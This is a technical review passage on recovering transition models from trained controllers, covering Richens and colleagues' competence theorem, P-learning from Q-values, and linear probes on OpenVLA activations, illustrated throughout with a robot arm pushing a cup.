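A second theorem in the same paper concerns *myopic* controllers, which are competent only at goals that the next state must satisfy. Suppose such a controller makes the low push whenever the goal is an upright cup. This shows that the low push is no worse than the high one, but the chances of a fall could be 1 per cent for the low push and 30 for the high, or 40 and 41, or equal. Richens and colleagues use the case of equal chances in their proof. If all actions had the same effects, any pattern of one-step choices would be optimal whatever those effects were, so the choices put no limit on any transition probability. The ten-push goal avoids this problem because the controller's choice depends on how the unknown probability compares with a count that the investigator has set.

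A controller trained for a single task also reveals little, even if it plans far ahead. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that an optimal policy for one reward contains S log A bits of information about its environment, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. The full transition model has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy supplies about a fortieth of a bit for each. The earlier theorem gets its precision from the variety of goals.

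### Recovering a model from imperfect controllers

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten controllers on each amount of random movement, from 500 to 10,000 steps. To extract the models, they used simpler questions that offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. For the push at 9 centimetres, a competent arm would choose three upright results in a row (probability 0.34) over a single fall (0.30), but a single fall over four upright results in a row (0.24). These two choices place the probability of an upright result between 0.68 and 0.72.

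The average error in the recovered probabilities fell with more training and with deeper questions:

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every controller failed completely at some goals, regardless of its training or the depth of the goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked because the average failure rate was low. This is encouraging, since real controllers also tend to be good at some goals and very bad at others.

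However, the test was easier than it sounds, because each controller had learned an explicit transition model from its training data and used it to plan. The procedure had no access to this model, but it was known to exist, so the experiment does not show that the method works on a model-free controller.

For the controllers trained on 500 steps, deeper questions barely reduced the error, which stayed near 0.155. These controllers answered each question in the way that was best according to their own models, so deeper questions could only bring the estimates closer to those models. The remaining error must therefore come mostly from inaccuracies in the models, which the procedure had in effect recovered.

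### The true dynamics or the controller's own model

The main theorem is about the true dynamics. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they are not trying to recover the model that a controller uses to generate its actions. They obtain that model from a variant with a different fourth premise. Let M be the controller's own model. Instead of assuming that the controller succeeds in the real environment, the variant assumes that its choices are nearly the best ones according to M:

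P_M(success | controller) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest success probability possible under M.

The procedure and the error bound stay the same, but the estimates now approximate M. An investigator therefore gets the same numbers in both cases and needs other evidence to decide what they describe.

Suppose the arm's model gives the cup a 0.9 probability of staying upright after a 9-centimetre push, when the true probability is 0.7. The arm then keeps its gripper closed up to k = 8 and opens it at k = 9, so the estimate is 8.5/10 = 0.85. An auditor who assumes that the arm is competent will wrongly report that the push is safe 85 per cent of the time. An auditor who assumes only that the arm follows its own model will report that the model gives the push an 85 per cent chance of being safe, which is close to the model's actual figure of 0.9.

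This does not contradict the main theorem, because the mistaken arm violates its fourth premise. At k = 8 the arm bets on more than eight upright results, which has a true probability of 0.15, when the alternative has a probability of 0.85. That is a failure rate of 82 per cent. An arm that is highly competent at these particular goals cannot be badly wrong about the push, but an arm whose daily work is moving cups with low pushes can be excellent at that work and still make this mistake. So a high success rate on ordinary tasks is no reason to treat the extracted model as a description of the world.

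An auditor measuring δ on the test goals would need the true transition probabilities, because δ compares the controller with the best possible one. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, take the true probability from an outside source, such as a simulator or logged data. Their procedure examines one transition at a time and certifies it only if the true probability is consistent with the controller's answers. For certified transitions, their error bound has one term that shrinks as 1/n and another proportional to δ. In their test at a depth of 100, this bound guarantees an error below 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original bound.

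The low error on certified transitions is partly due to the filter, which rejects transitions where the controller's answers conflict with the truth. A test in a maze with 625 states is more informative. When Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the controller found near-optimal routes to both. It behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones. They draw no conclusion about why it fails at uncertified transitions, since the cause could be a wrong model or bad planning.

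They also prove that an investigator cannot recover the truth just by finding a model that makes the behaviour look sensible. If a controller does badly at a set of goals, the investigator can construct a false model in which the same behaviour would succeed. For example, a robot arm that keeps knocking cups over by pushing them too high up would do well in a world where such pushes didn't tip cups over.

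Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) name the missing assumption in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They call a system *grounded* in an environment if its expectations about the effects of its decisions match the real effects there. They consider this a reasonable assumption for a system trained there by reinforcement learning. Even a grounded system can have more than one possible model. In one of their examples, two models of a medical AI agree on every observed effect of its treatments but favour opposite treatments once a second drug fixes the patient's blood pressure. Adapting to changes of this kind, which Richens and Everitt studied in 2024, requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

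An auditor can at least look for signs that the controller has no consistent model. As k rises, the controller should switch from one alternative to the other only once, apart from some wavering where the odds are close. The estimates for all the possible results of one push should also add up to about 1. A controller that fails these checks may not be processing the questions as intended, in which case the estimates don't describe the world or the controller's expectations.

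### How the result differs from older ones

Recovering beliefs from choices is an old idea in decision theory. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that someone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if they were maximising expected utility under a definite set of beliefs. His theorem fits both beliefs and utilities to behaviour, and the beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues point out that it may even be possible to fit a model and a utility function to an agent that acts at random. Savage's theorem also requires a complete ranking of the available actions. The variant for the controller's own model requires only the action the controller selects and tolerates some inconsistency, but the investigator has to know what the controller is trying to achieve.

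Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's reward from its policy and a known environment. The procedure of Richens and colleagues derives the environment from a policy and its goals. It needs many goals to identify an environment, just as inverse reinforcement learning needs policies from several environments to identify a reward fully.

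An auditor who is wrong about the arm's goal will therefore also be wrong about its world model. Suppose training has given the arm a general tendency to avoid knocking cups over, whatever goal it receives. It may then stick with "more than k upright" even when "at most k" is likelier, because "at most k" requires some cups to fall. The arm would switch too late, making the estimate of how often cups stay upright too high, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the arm underestimates how often they fall.

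The third comparison is with the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds to a system's states so as to make the outcomes as predictable as possible, measured by entropy. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Using one response more often and the other less could make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator is not optimal. If both responses lead to the same outcome, one of them is unnecessary. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives a single response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

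Such a mapping predicts nothing. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may be equally successful without being models, though they describe those as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Whenever a system succeeds at regulation, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs that change consistently with what it senses. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the resulting model may be trivial. Neither theorem gives an auditor a number for what the arm's controller predicts about a push at 9 centimetres. The result from Richens and colleagues does, but it requires the controller to be competent at many goals, while the regulator theorems require success at only one.

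### From twenty states to a robot arm

Real robots depart from every premise of the theorem, but randomness is among the easier departures to handle. Many controllers sample their actions, so the same question can get different answers. Santiago Cifuentes proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the result still holds for such controllers if δ is below one half. At one half, a controller could toss a coin every time and reveal nothing. The investigator now looks for the point where the controller starts to favour the other alternative, which in practice means asking each question many times. The estimate is also less precise. For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and 100 tries, the error bound rises from 0.048 to 0.074.

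Cifuentes also extends the theorem to partly observed environments. The result holds even if every state looks identical to the controller, which Cifuentes explains by how the goals are defined. They refer to true states that the controller may be unable to see, so it can achieve a goal without detecting that it has done so. They also have no time limit, so a controller that moves at random will eventually reach any state it needs. Only the first decision, between the two alternatives, takes knowledge. The extension is less useful for robots than it seems, because they usually work from camera images and with limited time. If the goals referred to observations instead, a controller could be optimal without knowing the true transition probabilities, and a time penalty might also make the theorem false.

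Requiring competence at every goal is too strong. Lu and colleagues prove that any controller of a common type that is less than optimal will violate any fixed δ below 1 once goals are deep enough. For example, a controller that is 99 per cent as good as the best at one step falls below 10 per cent of the best when it has to repeat that step 230 times. But the theorem requires competence only up to a chosen depth, and its proof uses only n of the enormous number of possible goals. Those goals can also be simpler. The goal "upright at most seven times in ten" allows a choice among 968 different sequences of results. Cifuentes uses goals that offer just two sequences, as in the comparison of three upright results with one fall, and the error still shrinks almost as fast as 1/n.

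The physical premises are harder to satisfy. Seven joints with 100 positions each have 10¹⁴ combinations, not counting the cup's states. An auditor could group these into a few coarse states, such as "upright" and "fallen", but the outcome of a push would depend on details that the grouping leaves out, including friction. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovers models in continuous simulated tasks, but from Q-values instead of choices. Transition probabilities also change as gripper pads wear or a table gets wet. A broken cup cannot return to the upright state, which violates the assumption that every state is reachable from every other. A person who replaces broken cups could count as part of the environment, provided the controller has learned to expect replacements.

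The largest gap is that current robot controllers cannot accept the questions as goals. V-JEPA 2-AC receives its goal as an image, and no single image can express "more than six times in ten". A VLA accepts sentences, but it is trained on instructions such as "push the cup to the mark", and nothing suggests that it would respond sensibly to a bet about ten pushes. It would still move, and the procedure would turn those movements into a probability. Even on ordinary goals, the performance of OpenVLA and π0 collapses when objects are shifted slightly, which amounts to a failure rate of 1 if a better controller could still do the task.

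Richens and colleagues suggest starting with reinforcement-learning agents that already take logical formulas as goals and generalise to formulas they have not seen. So far, Richens's group and Lu's group have tested their procedures only in small simulated environments. A first test on a robot arm would be more realistic if it covered a few decisive transitions rather than the whole model. It would use a controller trained on repeated-push goals and a simulator that supplies the true frequencies.

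## What a controller's value estimates reveal

A choice between two pushes shows only which one the controller rates higher. A controller trained with Q-values also computes a score for each push under every goal it has learned, and an investigator who can read those scores doesn't need to offer it bets about ten pushes in a row. Letcher and colleagues compare the two approaches for an environment with 100 states and 10 actions. The procedure of Richens and colleagues, with goals 100 subgoals deep, would need a controller competent at 10 million goals. Exact Q-values for 100 simple goals would be enough, even if the policy they describe is a bad one.

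### Running Q-learning in reverse

For a controller that receives a goal g, the equation behind Q-values becomes

Q(s,a,g) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [r(s',g) + γV(s',g)].

The bracketed term, M(s',g) for short, is the worth of landing in state s' while pursuing g. V(s',g) is the average of the Q-values in s', weighted by how often the policy picks each action. An investigator who has the Q-values, the policy, the reward function and the discount γ can therefore calculate M, leaving P as the only unknown.

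In Q-learning, the environment fixes P, and training adjusts the Q-values until the two sides of the equation agree. Letcher and colleagues call their method *P-learning* because it fixes the Q-values and adjusts P. For each state and action, this means solving a set of linear equations, one per goal:

M P(s,a) = Q(s,a).

Here M is a table with a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state, P(s,a) is the list of transition probabilities, and Q(s,a) is the list of Q-values.

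For example, the push at 9 centimetres has two possible outcomes. The goal can be for the cup to stand or to lie on its side.

| Goal | Worth if upright | Worth if fallen | Q-value of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup standing | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| Cup on its side | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 |

The wrong outcome is still worth 0.4 because the arm may be able to correct it later. If p is the probability that the cup stays upright, the first row gives 1.0p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.82, so p = 0.7. The second row gives 0.4p + 1.0(1 − p) = 0.58, so p is again 0.7. The extracted probabilities are therefore 0.7 for upright and 0.3 for fallen. Because they must add up to 1, one goal is enough to find them here, and the other serves as a check. If the second Q-value had been 0.70, the two rows would have given p = 0.7 and p = 0.5, and no transition model would have fitted both.

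For some goals, the Q-values give no information about p. If the goal is for the cup to be anywhere on the table, both outcomes are worth 1.0, so the push has a Q-value of 1.0 whatever p is. P-learning still returns an estimate of p in this case. It starts from a guess and improves it step by step, and Letcher and colleagues prove that any part of the guess that the Q-values don't determine stays the same. An investigator who starts from a guess of 90 per cent will therefore get 90 per cent back. Repeating the extraction from different guesses would expose this.

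A goal that gives the outcomes nearly equal worth is almost as bad. If the outcomes are worth 1.0 and 0.4, a Q-value that is 0.03 too high raises the estimate of p by 0.05. If they are worth 1.0 and 0.9, the same error raises it by 0.30.

In large or continuous environments, M is too large to write out in full, so Letcher and colleagues train a second network to output the next state for a given state and action. They adjust it until the two sides of the equation agree as closely as possible on sampled states, actions and goals. This requires no further trials in the environment, and it took less than ten seconds in their experiments with continuous states.

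### How many goals it takes

Letcher and colleagues prove how many goals are enough to determine P uniquely, assuming exact Q-values:

| Environment | Sufficient goals |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, finitely many states | 1 |
| Random, at most N outcomes per action, investigator knows which | N − 1 |
| Random, at most N outcomes per action, investigator doesn't know which | 2N − 1 |
| Random, n states, any outcome possible | n |
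| Deterministic, continuous | One around every point, or 2d + 1 under stricter conditions |
| Random, continuous | Enough to fill a region, if the policy is the same for every goal |

The results for finite environments hold for almost every reward function, and a tiny random change to the reward function would remove any exception. A push might leave the cup on the mark, past the mark or on its side. An investigator who knows that these are the only three possible outcomes needs two goals, such as "on the mark" and "upright anywhere", but one who doesn't know this needs five goals for the guarantee to hold.

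In a deterministic environment, the investigator only has to find the state whose worth equals the action's Q-value, provided no two states are worth the same. A common reward in robotics, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, can violate this condition because states equally far from the goal may have equal values. Adding random noise to the rewards before training breaks the ties. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) had already shown that a converged value function encodes the dynamics, but only for one goal in a deterministic environment. Letcher and colleagues object that its main assumption, roughly that states far apart must have very different values, rarely holds in practice.

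In the continuous case, d is the number of variables that describe the state. An arm with two joints has two angles and two speeds, so d = 4 and nine goals would be enough. This count applies only if the reward falls off smoothly around each target, the value function is equally smooth, and the policy doesn't depend on the goal. It therefore doesn't apply to a goal-conditioned controller, whose policy changes with the goal.

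Q-values for more policies or discounts can't replace Q-values for more goals. Letcher and colleagues construct environments with four or more states in which the Q-values for a single reward leave P undetermined, even if the investigator has them for every policy and every discount. The models consistent with those Q-values are value equivalent for that reward, as MuZero's model may be.

Real Q-values are only approximate, and their errors can carry over into the extracted model. In a random environment, the error in P is at most proportional to the error in the Q-values. In a deterministic environment, the method extracts the correct next state as long as the error in the Q-values stays below Δ/(2(1 + γm)), where Δ is the smallest difference in worth between two states and m is the number of actions. With a larger error, it may pick an entirely different state.

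### Grids, a simulated arm and a car

Letcher and colleagues trained model-free controllers with a variant of Q-learning, extracted a model from each, and gave each model to a standard planner. They then tested the planner on goals that the controller had never trained on. If the extracted model were badly wrong, the plans should fail.

FourRooms is a grid of 68 cells, and its new goals included unsafe cells that end the attempt without reward. In the deterministic version, one training goal with noisy rewards gave a perfect model. In a windy version, where half of all moves go sideways, four goals brought the planner within about 1 per cent of the best possible return. In a third version, where four cells teleport the controller to a random place in the opposite room, 20 goals brought the planner within about 0.1 per cent, although the theorem guarantees success only with 68.

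The extraction was easier because it assumed a single outcome per move in the deterministic version and considered only the current cell and its four neighbours in the windy one. *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, a poster on earlier experiments with the same number of cells, reports a perfect model only with 40 goals. With 35, the planner reached the goal by a poor route, and with 30 its behaviour was dangerous. An investigator could have detected the shortage of goals by counting the independent equations in M, but the extracted probabilities alone might have looked complete.

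Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints like the one that pushes the cup, is closer to robotics. Its only task is to bring its fingertip to a target. The controller trained on four targets, each one arm segment's length from the shoulder, with a reward of 1 for coming within 0.2 of the target. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57 (always guessing the average usually scores 1). The extracted model's error was 0.00012.

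The planner did nearly as well as possible on three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far out, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. The speed result is the most surprising because the training goals concerned only position. Letcher and colleagues point out that no weighted sum of the learned Q-functions could have produced the right scores for the angle and speed goals.

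P-learning can extract such a good model from such poor Q-values because it depends more on their consistency with each other than on their accuracy. The four target zones cover only 4 per cent of the area that the fingertip can reach. Everywhere else the reward is 0 and the equation reduces to Q(s,a,g) = γV(s',g). If the true value of the next state is 0.50 and γ is 0.99, the action's true Q-value is 0.495. A network that underestimates everything by 40 per cent gives 0.30 and 0.297. Both numbers are wrong, but they still satisfy the equation for the same next state. Q-learning also compares the two sides of the equation on real transitions, so it pushes the network towards this consistency long before the values are accurate.

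In the third test, MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One controller trained on four positions and another on four speeds. The model extracted from the first controller had a normalised error of 0.0067. As before, a planner using the model handled new goals well, including reaching the top without exceeding a speed limit.

The two controllers' models were nearly identical. The squared difference between them was 0.00017, about 42 times smaller than the squared error of each against the true dynamics, which was about 0.0072. Letcher and colleagues suggest that controllers trained on a few goals about some variables tend to encode an accurate model of all of them, though they leave this for future work. However, the two models also share almost all of their error. If their errors were independent, the squared difference between the models would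 be about the sum of their squared errors, or 0.014, but it is only about 1 per cent of that. The controllers had different goals, so the shared error more likely comes from something the two runs had in common, such as the type of Q-network or the method of extraction. Auditors who extract the same model from two controllers should therefore not treat the agreement as evidence that the model is right.

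### How much comes from the extraction

An accurate model can be extracted from these Q-values, but that doesn't show that the controller itself makes the same predictions. A controller of this kind picks the action with the highest Q-value and doesn't need to predict the next state. In the tests on new goals, a separate planner used the extracted model; the controller itself could not have pursued a speed goal.

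Letcher and colleagues show that if there are as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values yields exactly one solution, even if the numbers are arbitrary, so a unique solution proves very little. The solution may not consist of valid probabilities. If the Q-values in the cup example were 0.30 and 0.90, the equations would give −0.07 for upright and 0.93 for fallen. Such a result is a useful warning that no transition model lies behind the Q-values, but a network that can output only valid probabilities would hide it. The best valid fit, by least squares, is that the cup falls with certainty, and the only sign of the problem is a mismatch of 0.1 in each equation. An auditor should therefore check the remaining mismatch as well as the extracted model.

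The auditor also supplies the rewards, and a mistake in them changes the result. If the developers subtracted 0.2 for a fallen cup and the auditor didn't know, the auditor would calculate the value of a fallen cup as 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the first row of the table would give p = 0.55. That is far higher than the probability of a fall that the Q-values imply under the correct rewards.

The form of the extraction network matters too. For Reacher and MountainCar, it computes the next state as the current state plus a correction that starts close to zero. Before training, it therefore predicts that almost nothing moves, which is nearly right over a single short step. The car in MountainCar covers at most 0.07 units per step on a track 1.8 units long. If the normalised error is relative to the variance of the next state, a model in which the car never moved would score about 0.006, slightly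 better than the extracted model's 0.0067. The planning results are therefore much stronger evidence than the low error, because a model in which the car never moves can't be used to plan a way out of the valley. The shared starting point could also explain part of the resemblance between the two MountainCar models.

The sampling range raises a similar issue. In Reacher, the extraction used joint speeds between −1 and 1, but the new speed goal was 2 for both joints. The planner therefore needed predictions at speeds where the extraction had not compared the model with the Q-values. It succeeded anyway, which suggests that the extraction network extended a simple pattern correctly. That success is partly due to the network and may owe little to the controller.

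The best evidence that the Q-values contribute something comes from an experiment on Reacher with 42 sizes of Q-network, each trained ten times. The networks had one to six layers, with 32 to 2,048 units per layer. Controllers that earned higher returns yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error, and similar patterns appeared during training. Because the rewards and the method of extraction stayed the same, the differences between the models must come from the Q-values. The experiment doesn't show how much the rewards, the form of the network and the sampling each contribute, because none of them varied. Running the same extraction on random Q-values would provide a baseline.

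Even a model that comes entirely from the Q-values can mislead an auditor. In Reacher, the extracted model was far more accurate than the scores the controller used to choose its actions. The model extracted from a similar arm might correctly give a high push a 30 per cent chance of tipping the cup, while the controller still scores that push highest because its values are wrong in some other way. The auditor would conclude that the controller has learned about the danger, but the arm would keep knocking cups over.

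In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examine values without solving for P. They change only one thing in a situation and record how the controller's estimate of future reward changes. Their controller plays Crafter, a survival game, and they conclude that its value function forms a world model after long training. For the cup, one could replace bare laminate with a rubber mat in the image and see whether the estimate falls. If it did, the network would have learned that mats are bad for the reward, but a single value can't show why.

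Their controller also learned by PPO, a method in which one part of the network, the critic, estimates values and another part chooses actions. The critic guides training, but the finished controller can run without it. A model extracted from the critic may therefore have influenced what the controller learned without affecting its current actions.

### Which robots the method could be used on

P-learning requires access to the Q-values, the policy and the rewards, so it suits a developer or an auditor with the developer's cooperation. Letcher and colleagues don't cover partial observability, which is normal for a robot with a camera. They also leave open the case of a goal-conditioned controller in a continuous environment with random outcomes, as with a cup on an uneven table. They tested the method only in simulations whose states consist of a few numbers or a grid cell. In an earlier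 draft, they note that anyone who can run the environment and only wants a model of it would do better to train one from scratch, so the method is of interest mainly for what it may reveal about an existing controller.

Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations and have no Q-values to read. A developer could run a VLA many times, score the results and train a new network to estimate the VLA's Q-values, but P-learning would then recover what the new network learned from those runs, rather than what the VLA had learned. For example, if a VLA never predicts that a cup will fall, cups would still fall in some of its runs, and the extracted model would predict those falls correctly.

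## Probing activations for expected changes

Even without Q-values, anyone who can run a VLA can record its activations for every image. Probes can convert a planner's latents into centimetres and degrees, but probing a VLA for expected changes is harder because most VLAs output no prediction to convert. The investigator has to choose a future quantity, such as the cup's tilt one second from now, and test whether a simple formula can compute it from the current activations.

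### Fitting and scoring a probe

A linear probe estimates a quantity y as

ŷ = w·h + b,

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the investigator fits to examples with known y. The controller's own weights stay fixed. Because h may contain thousands of numbers, an unrestricted fit would pick up coincidences in the examples, so investigators usually penalise large values in w. Ridge regression penalises their squares. Lasso penalises their absolute values, which sets many of them to zero. A nonlinear probe replaces the formula with a small network.

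Investigators compute the score, R², on held-out data, which played no part in the fit:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average of y in the held-out data. Suppose the cup's tilt in four held-out images is 0, 0, 10 and 30 degrees, and the probe gives 2, 3, 12 and 23. The squared errors add up to 66 and the squared distances from the average to 600, so R² is 0.89.

Images a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training images in the test set. *MotionMEM* (2026) avoids this by assigning whole episodes to five groups and testing the probe on each group after fitting it on the other four.

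A high score may still be due to the probe, since a large nonlinear probe can memorise its examples. One check is to fit the probe to shuffled labels, which no longer match the activations. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted nonlinear probes of increasing size to true and shuffled labels. The true labels gave much better results, even with large probes. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a similar control for explicit world models.

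A permutation test gives this check a p-value. The investigator shuffles the labels many times, refits the probe each time and counts how often a shuffled score equals or beats the real one. If none of 100 shuffles does, p is 1/101, just under 0.01. But shuffling labels image by image also destroys their smooth change from one image to the next, so any quantity that drifts slowly through an episode can pass the test. A stricter version swaps whole label sequences between episodes, keeping each in order.

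The information a probe finds may also come straight from the input. In *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026), a ridge probe located an object to within about 30 millimetres using latents trained on the robot's task. It did equally well with features from a standard image network trained only on ordinary photographs, so the probe's accuracy need not come from the robot training.

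### Expected changes in OpenVLA

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, by Marco Molinari and colleagues (2025), looks for a transition model in a VLA with 7 billion weights. The paper describes OpenVLA as trained by policy-based reinforcement learning, but it classes imitation of recorded demonstrations as a special case of that method. OpenVLA learned only by imitation, without rewards or trial and error, so the results provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning produces world models.

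The data came from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Molinari and colleagues used 100 episodes from each of its four sections, or 66,931 steps in all. At each step they recorded the activations at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30, averaged over the patches into which the network divides the image. The probes had to predict the change in the image embedding e, the list of numbers that represents the image at the network's input:

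Δe = e(t+K) − e(t).

The interval K was 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Predicting the future embedding itself would have been too easy, because consecutive images are so similar that copying the present embedding would score well. The probes were trained on the first 70 per cent of the data, tuned on the next 15 per cent and tested on the last 15 per cent.

The best test R² for each section and interval was:

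| LIBERO section | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Layer 7 gave the best results at one step, and layers 15 and 22 at 10 and 30 steps. Linear probes scored higher than nonlinear ones in 42 of 48 comparisons, although only 13 of the differences were clear at the 95 per cent level. Of 128 combinations of layer, probe type, interval and section, 123 had an R² above zero, and all 123 passed a permutation test with 100 shuffles.

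The main evidence comes from comparing probes on activations with probes that received only the present embedding. If the embedding alone predicted the change equally well, OpenVLA's later layers would have added nothing. The best probe on activations predicted the change better in every section and at every interval. In 12 of the 16 cases, however, that probe received the embedding as well as the activations, so the result mainly shows that the activations add something to the embedding. The best probes on activations were also selected from a larger pool, which covered four layers and two kinds of input.

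The advantage was less consistent in an early version of OpenVLA, where the embedding sometimes did better. It was also smaller in versions trained further on LIBERO. Molinari and colleagues conclude that a world model emerges through broad pretraining and that narrow training adds little. The LIBERO result is slightly awkward for this conclusion, because a controller that has practised these tasks should, if anything, better anticipate what its actions will do in them.

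### What else the probe could be reading

R² rises steeply with the interval. Molinari and colleagues attribute this to noise, which dominates the change from one image to the next but matters less over longer intervals. Part of the rise could also come from the subtraction in Δe. Suppose the cup can be anywhere along a 40-centimetre strip and its later position has nothing to do with its present one. If it is now at 38 centimetres, it will almost certainly be further left later, so the present position alone predicts much of the change. If present and later values have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, the best linear prediction of the change from the present value has

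R² = (1 − ρ)/2.

This score is 0.05 when ρ is 0.9, 0.25 when it is 0.5, and 0.5 when it is 0. A probe can therefore score 0.5 without any information about what will happen. The embedding baseline benefits from the same effect, so a probe's margin over that baseline is more informative than its score in the table.

Even a large margin wouldn't establish that the controller has a transition model. In any recorded episode, only one action follows each image, so the probe learns to predict what happens after the usual action. The paper's theoretical argument has the same limitation. It assumes a fixed policy, under which each embedding determines the next, e(t+1) = F(e(t)), and proves that a linear method can recover future values given unlimited data and enough suitable features. F has no input for the action, so for the cup, even a perfect copy of F would give the 2.5 per cent forecast, averaged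 over the demonstrators' habits, rather than the 30 per cent chance of a fall after a push at 9 centimetres.

Information about the robot's intended movement could give the activations an advantage over the embedding. The network is computing an action, and a moving arm changes the image. A probe that detected that the arm was about to move left would predict much of the change even if the activations contained nothing about the cup. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted probes for movement direction and gripper state to activations of π0.5. According to *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a linear probe can read such features accurately in π0.5 but only poorly in OpenVLA, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A baseline probe given OpenVLA's chosen action would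 have tested the explanation directly, but the study did not include one.

Task progress could have a similar effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a linear probe on π0.5 predicted the fraction of the task remaining with an R² of 0.95. The probe's output hardly changed when they named a different object in the instruction, so it probably relied on the image alone. Because demonstrations of the same task look alike, a probe can roughly predict the next 30 steps of a push from the fact that it is 40 per cent complete.

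Progress is especially informative when the scene determines what the robot does. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four controllers on LIBERO's Object section, where the OpenVLA probes had their highest scores. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the controllers still went for the original one in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials. They did not test OpenVLA, but if it behaves similarly, recognising the scene is almost enough to predict its movement. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) predicts how the state will change over 10 steps in LIBERO's Long section, using image and video networks that contain no robot policy. V-JEPA 2, which learned from video, does this better than two networks that learned from still images. Some of what looks like a controller's expectations may therefore come from general training on video.

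Even a probe that estimates the current state from OpenVLA's activations can be misleading. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, fitted a ridge probe for how far a drawer was open. On ordinary runs, in which the drawer moves as the arm pulls it, the probe's average error was only 3.9 millimetres. When they varied the drawer and the arm independently, combining six drawer positions with four arm positions, the average error rose to 76 millimetres, and moving the drawer by 100 millimetres changed the estimate by only about 15. The probe had apparently relied on other things that usually change with the drawer, such as the position of the arm.

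The activations may still have contained the drawer's position. When Kim and colleagues fitted probes to 36 images from the independent combinations, those probes responded better to the drawer than probes fitted to 36 ordinary images, though they did worse on ordinary runs. A weak result may therefore also be due to the probe. Averaging the activations is another possible cause. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* notes that Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that averaging over tokens destroys information critical to the robot's actions. The OpenVLA probes used such averages, so they may have missed predictions that exist only at particular places in the image.

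### Forcing a different action

To separate a transition model from a forecast, a tester needs predictions for actions that the controller would not normally choose. A policy has no ordinary input for them. Changing the instruction is an unreliable substitute, because controllers like those that Jiang and colleagues tested would usually make the same movement anyway. The tester can instead force the action, both in the simulator and inside the network:

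1. Save the complete state of the simulator just before a push and make several copies.
2. Execute a different push in each copy and record the result.
3. Run the controller on the image that all the copies share, but overwrite its action with each push in turn, and record the activations that follow.
4. Apply the same probe, fitted on other episodes, to each set of activations, and compare its predictions with the results.

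How to do step 3 depends on the controller. OpenVLA generates each action one token at a time, so the tester can replace the tokens and let the network continue. The probe must then read the activations at the replaced tokens or after them. The image patches come before the action tokens, and each position in a network like OpenVLA's draws only on earlier ones, so the patches' activations cannot depend on the action. The original OpenVLA probes averaged over image patches, so they would give the same prediction for every forced push. In π0.5, a separate module turns random numbers into a chunk of actions over several rounds, and the tester could replace the half-finished chunk.

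For two pushes a and a′, a simple score is the ratio of the predicted change to the real one, which Kim and colleagues call the gain when they apply it to states:

G = [ŷ(a′) − ŷ(a)] / [y(a′) − y(a)].

Suppose a push at 3 centimetres leaves the cup upright and a push at 11 centimetres tips it by 90 degrees. If the probe predicts 10 degrees for the low push and 14 for the high one, G is 0.04, and the forced action has made almost no difference to the prediction. If it predicts 5 and 80 degrees, G is 0.83.

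However, a high gain could still come from the probe. The replaced tokens contain the height of the push, and the probe may have learned from its own training examples that high pushes tip cups. A better test uses outcomes that depend on the push and the situation together, such as the final tilt of a cup on a bare table or on a visible rubber mat:

| Surface | Push at 3 cm | Push at 7 cm |
|---|---|---|
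| Bare table | 0° | 0° |
| Rubber mat | 0° | 90° |

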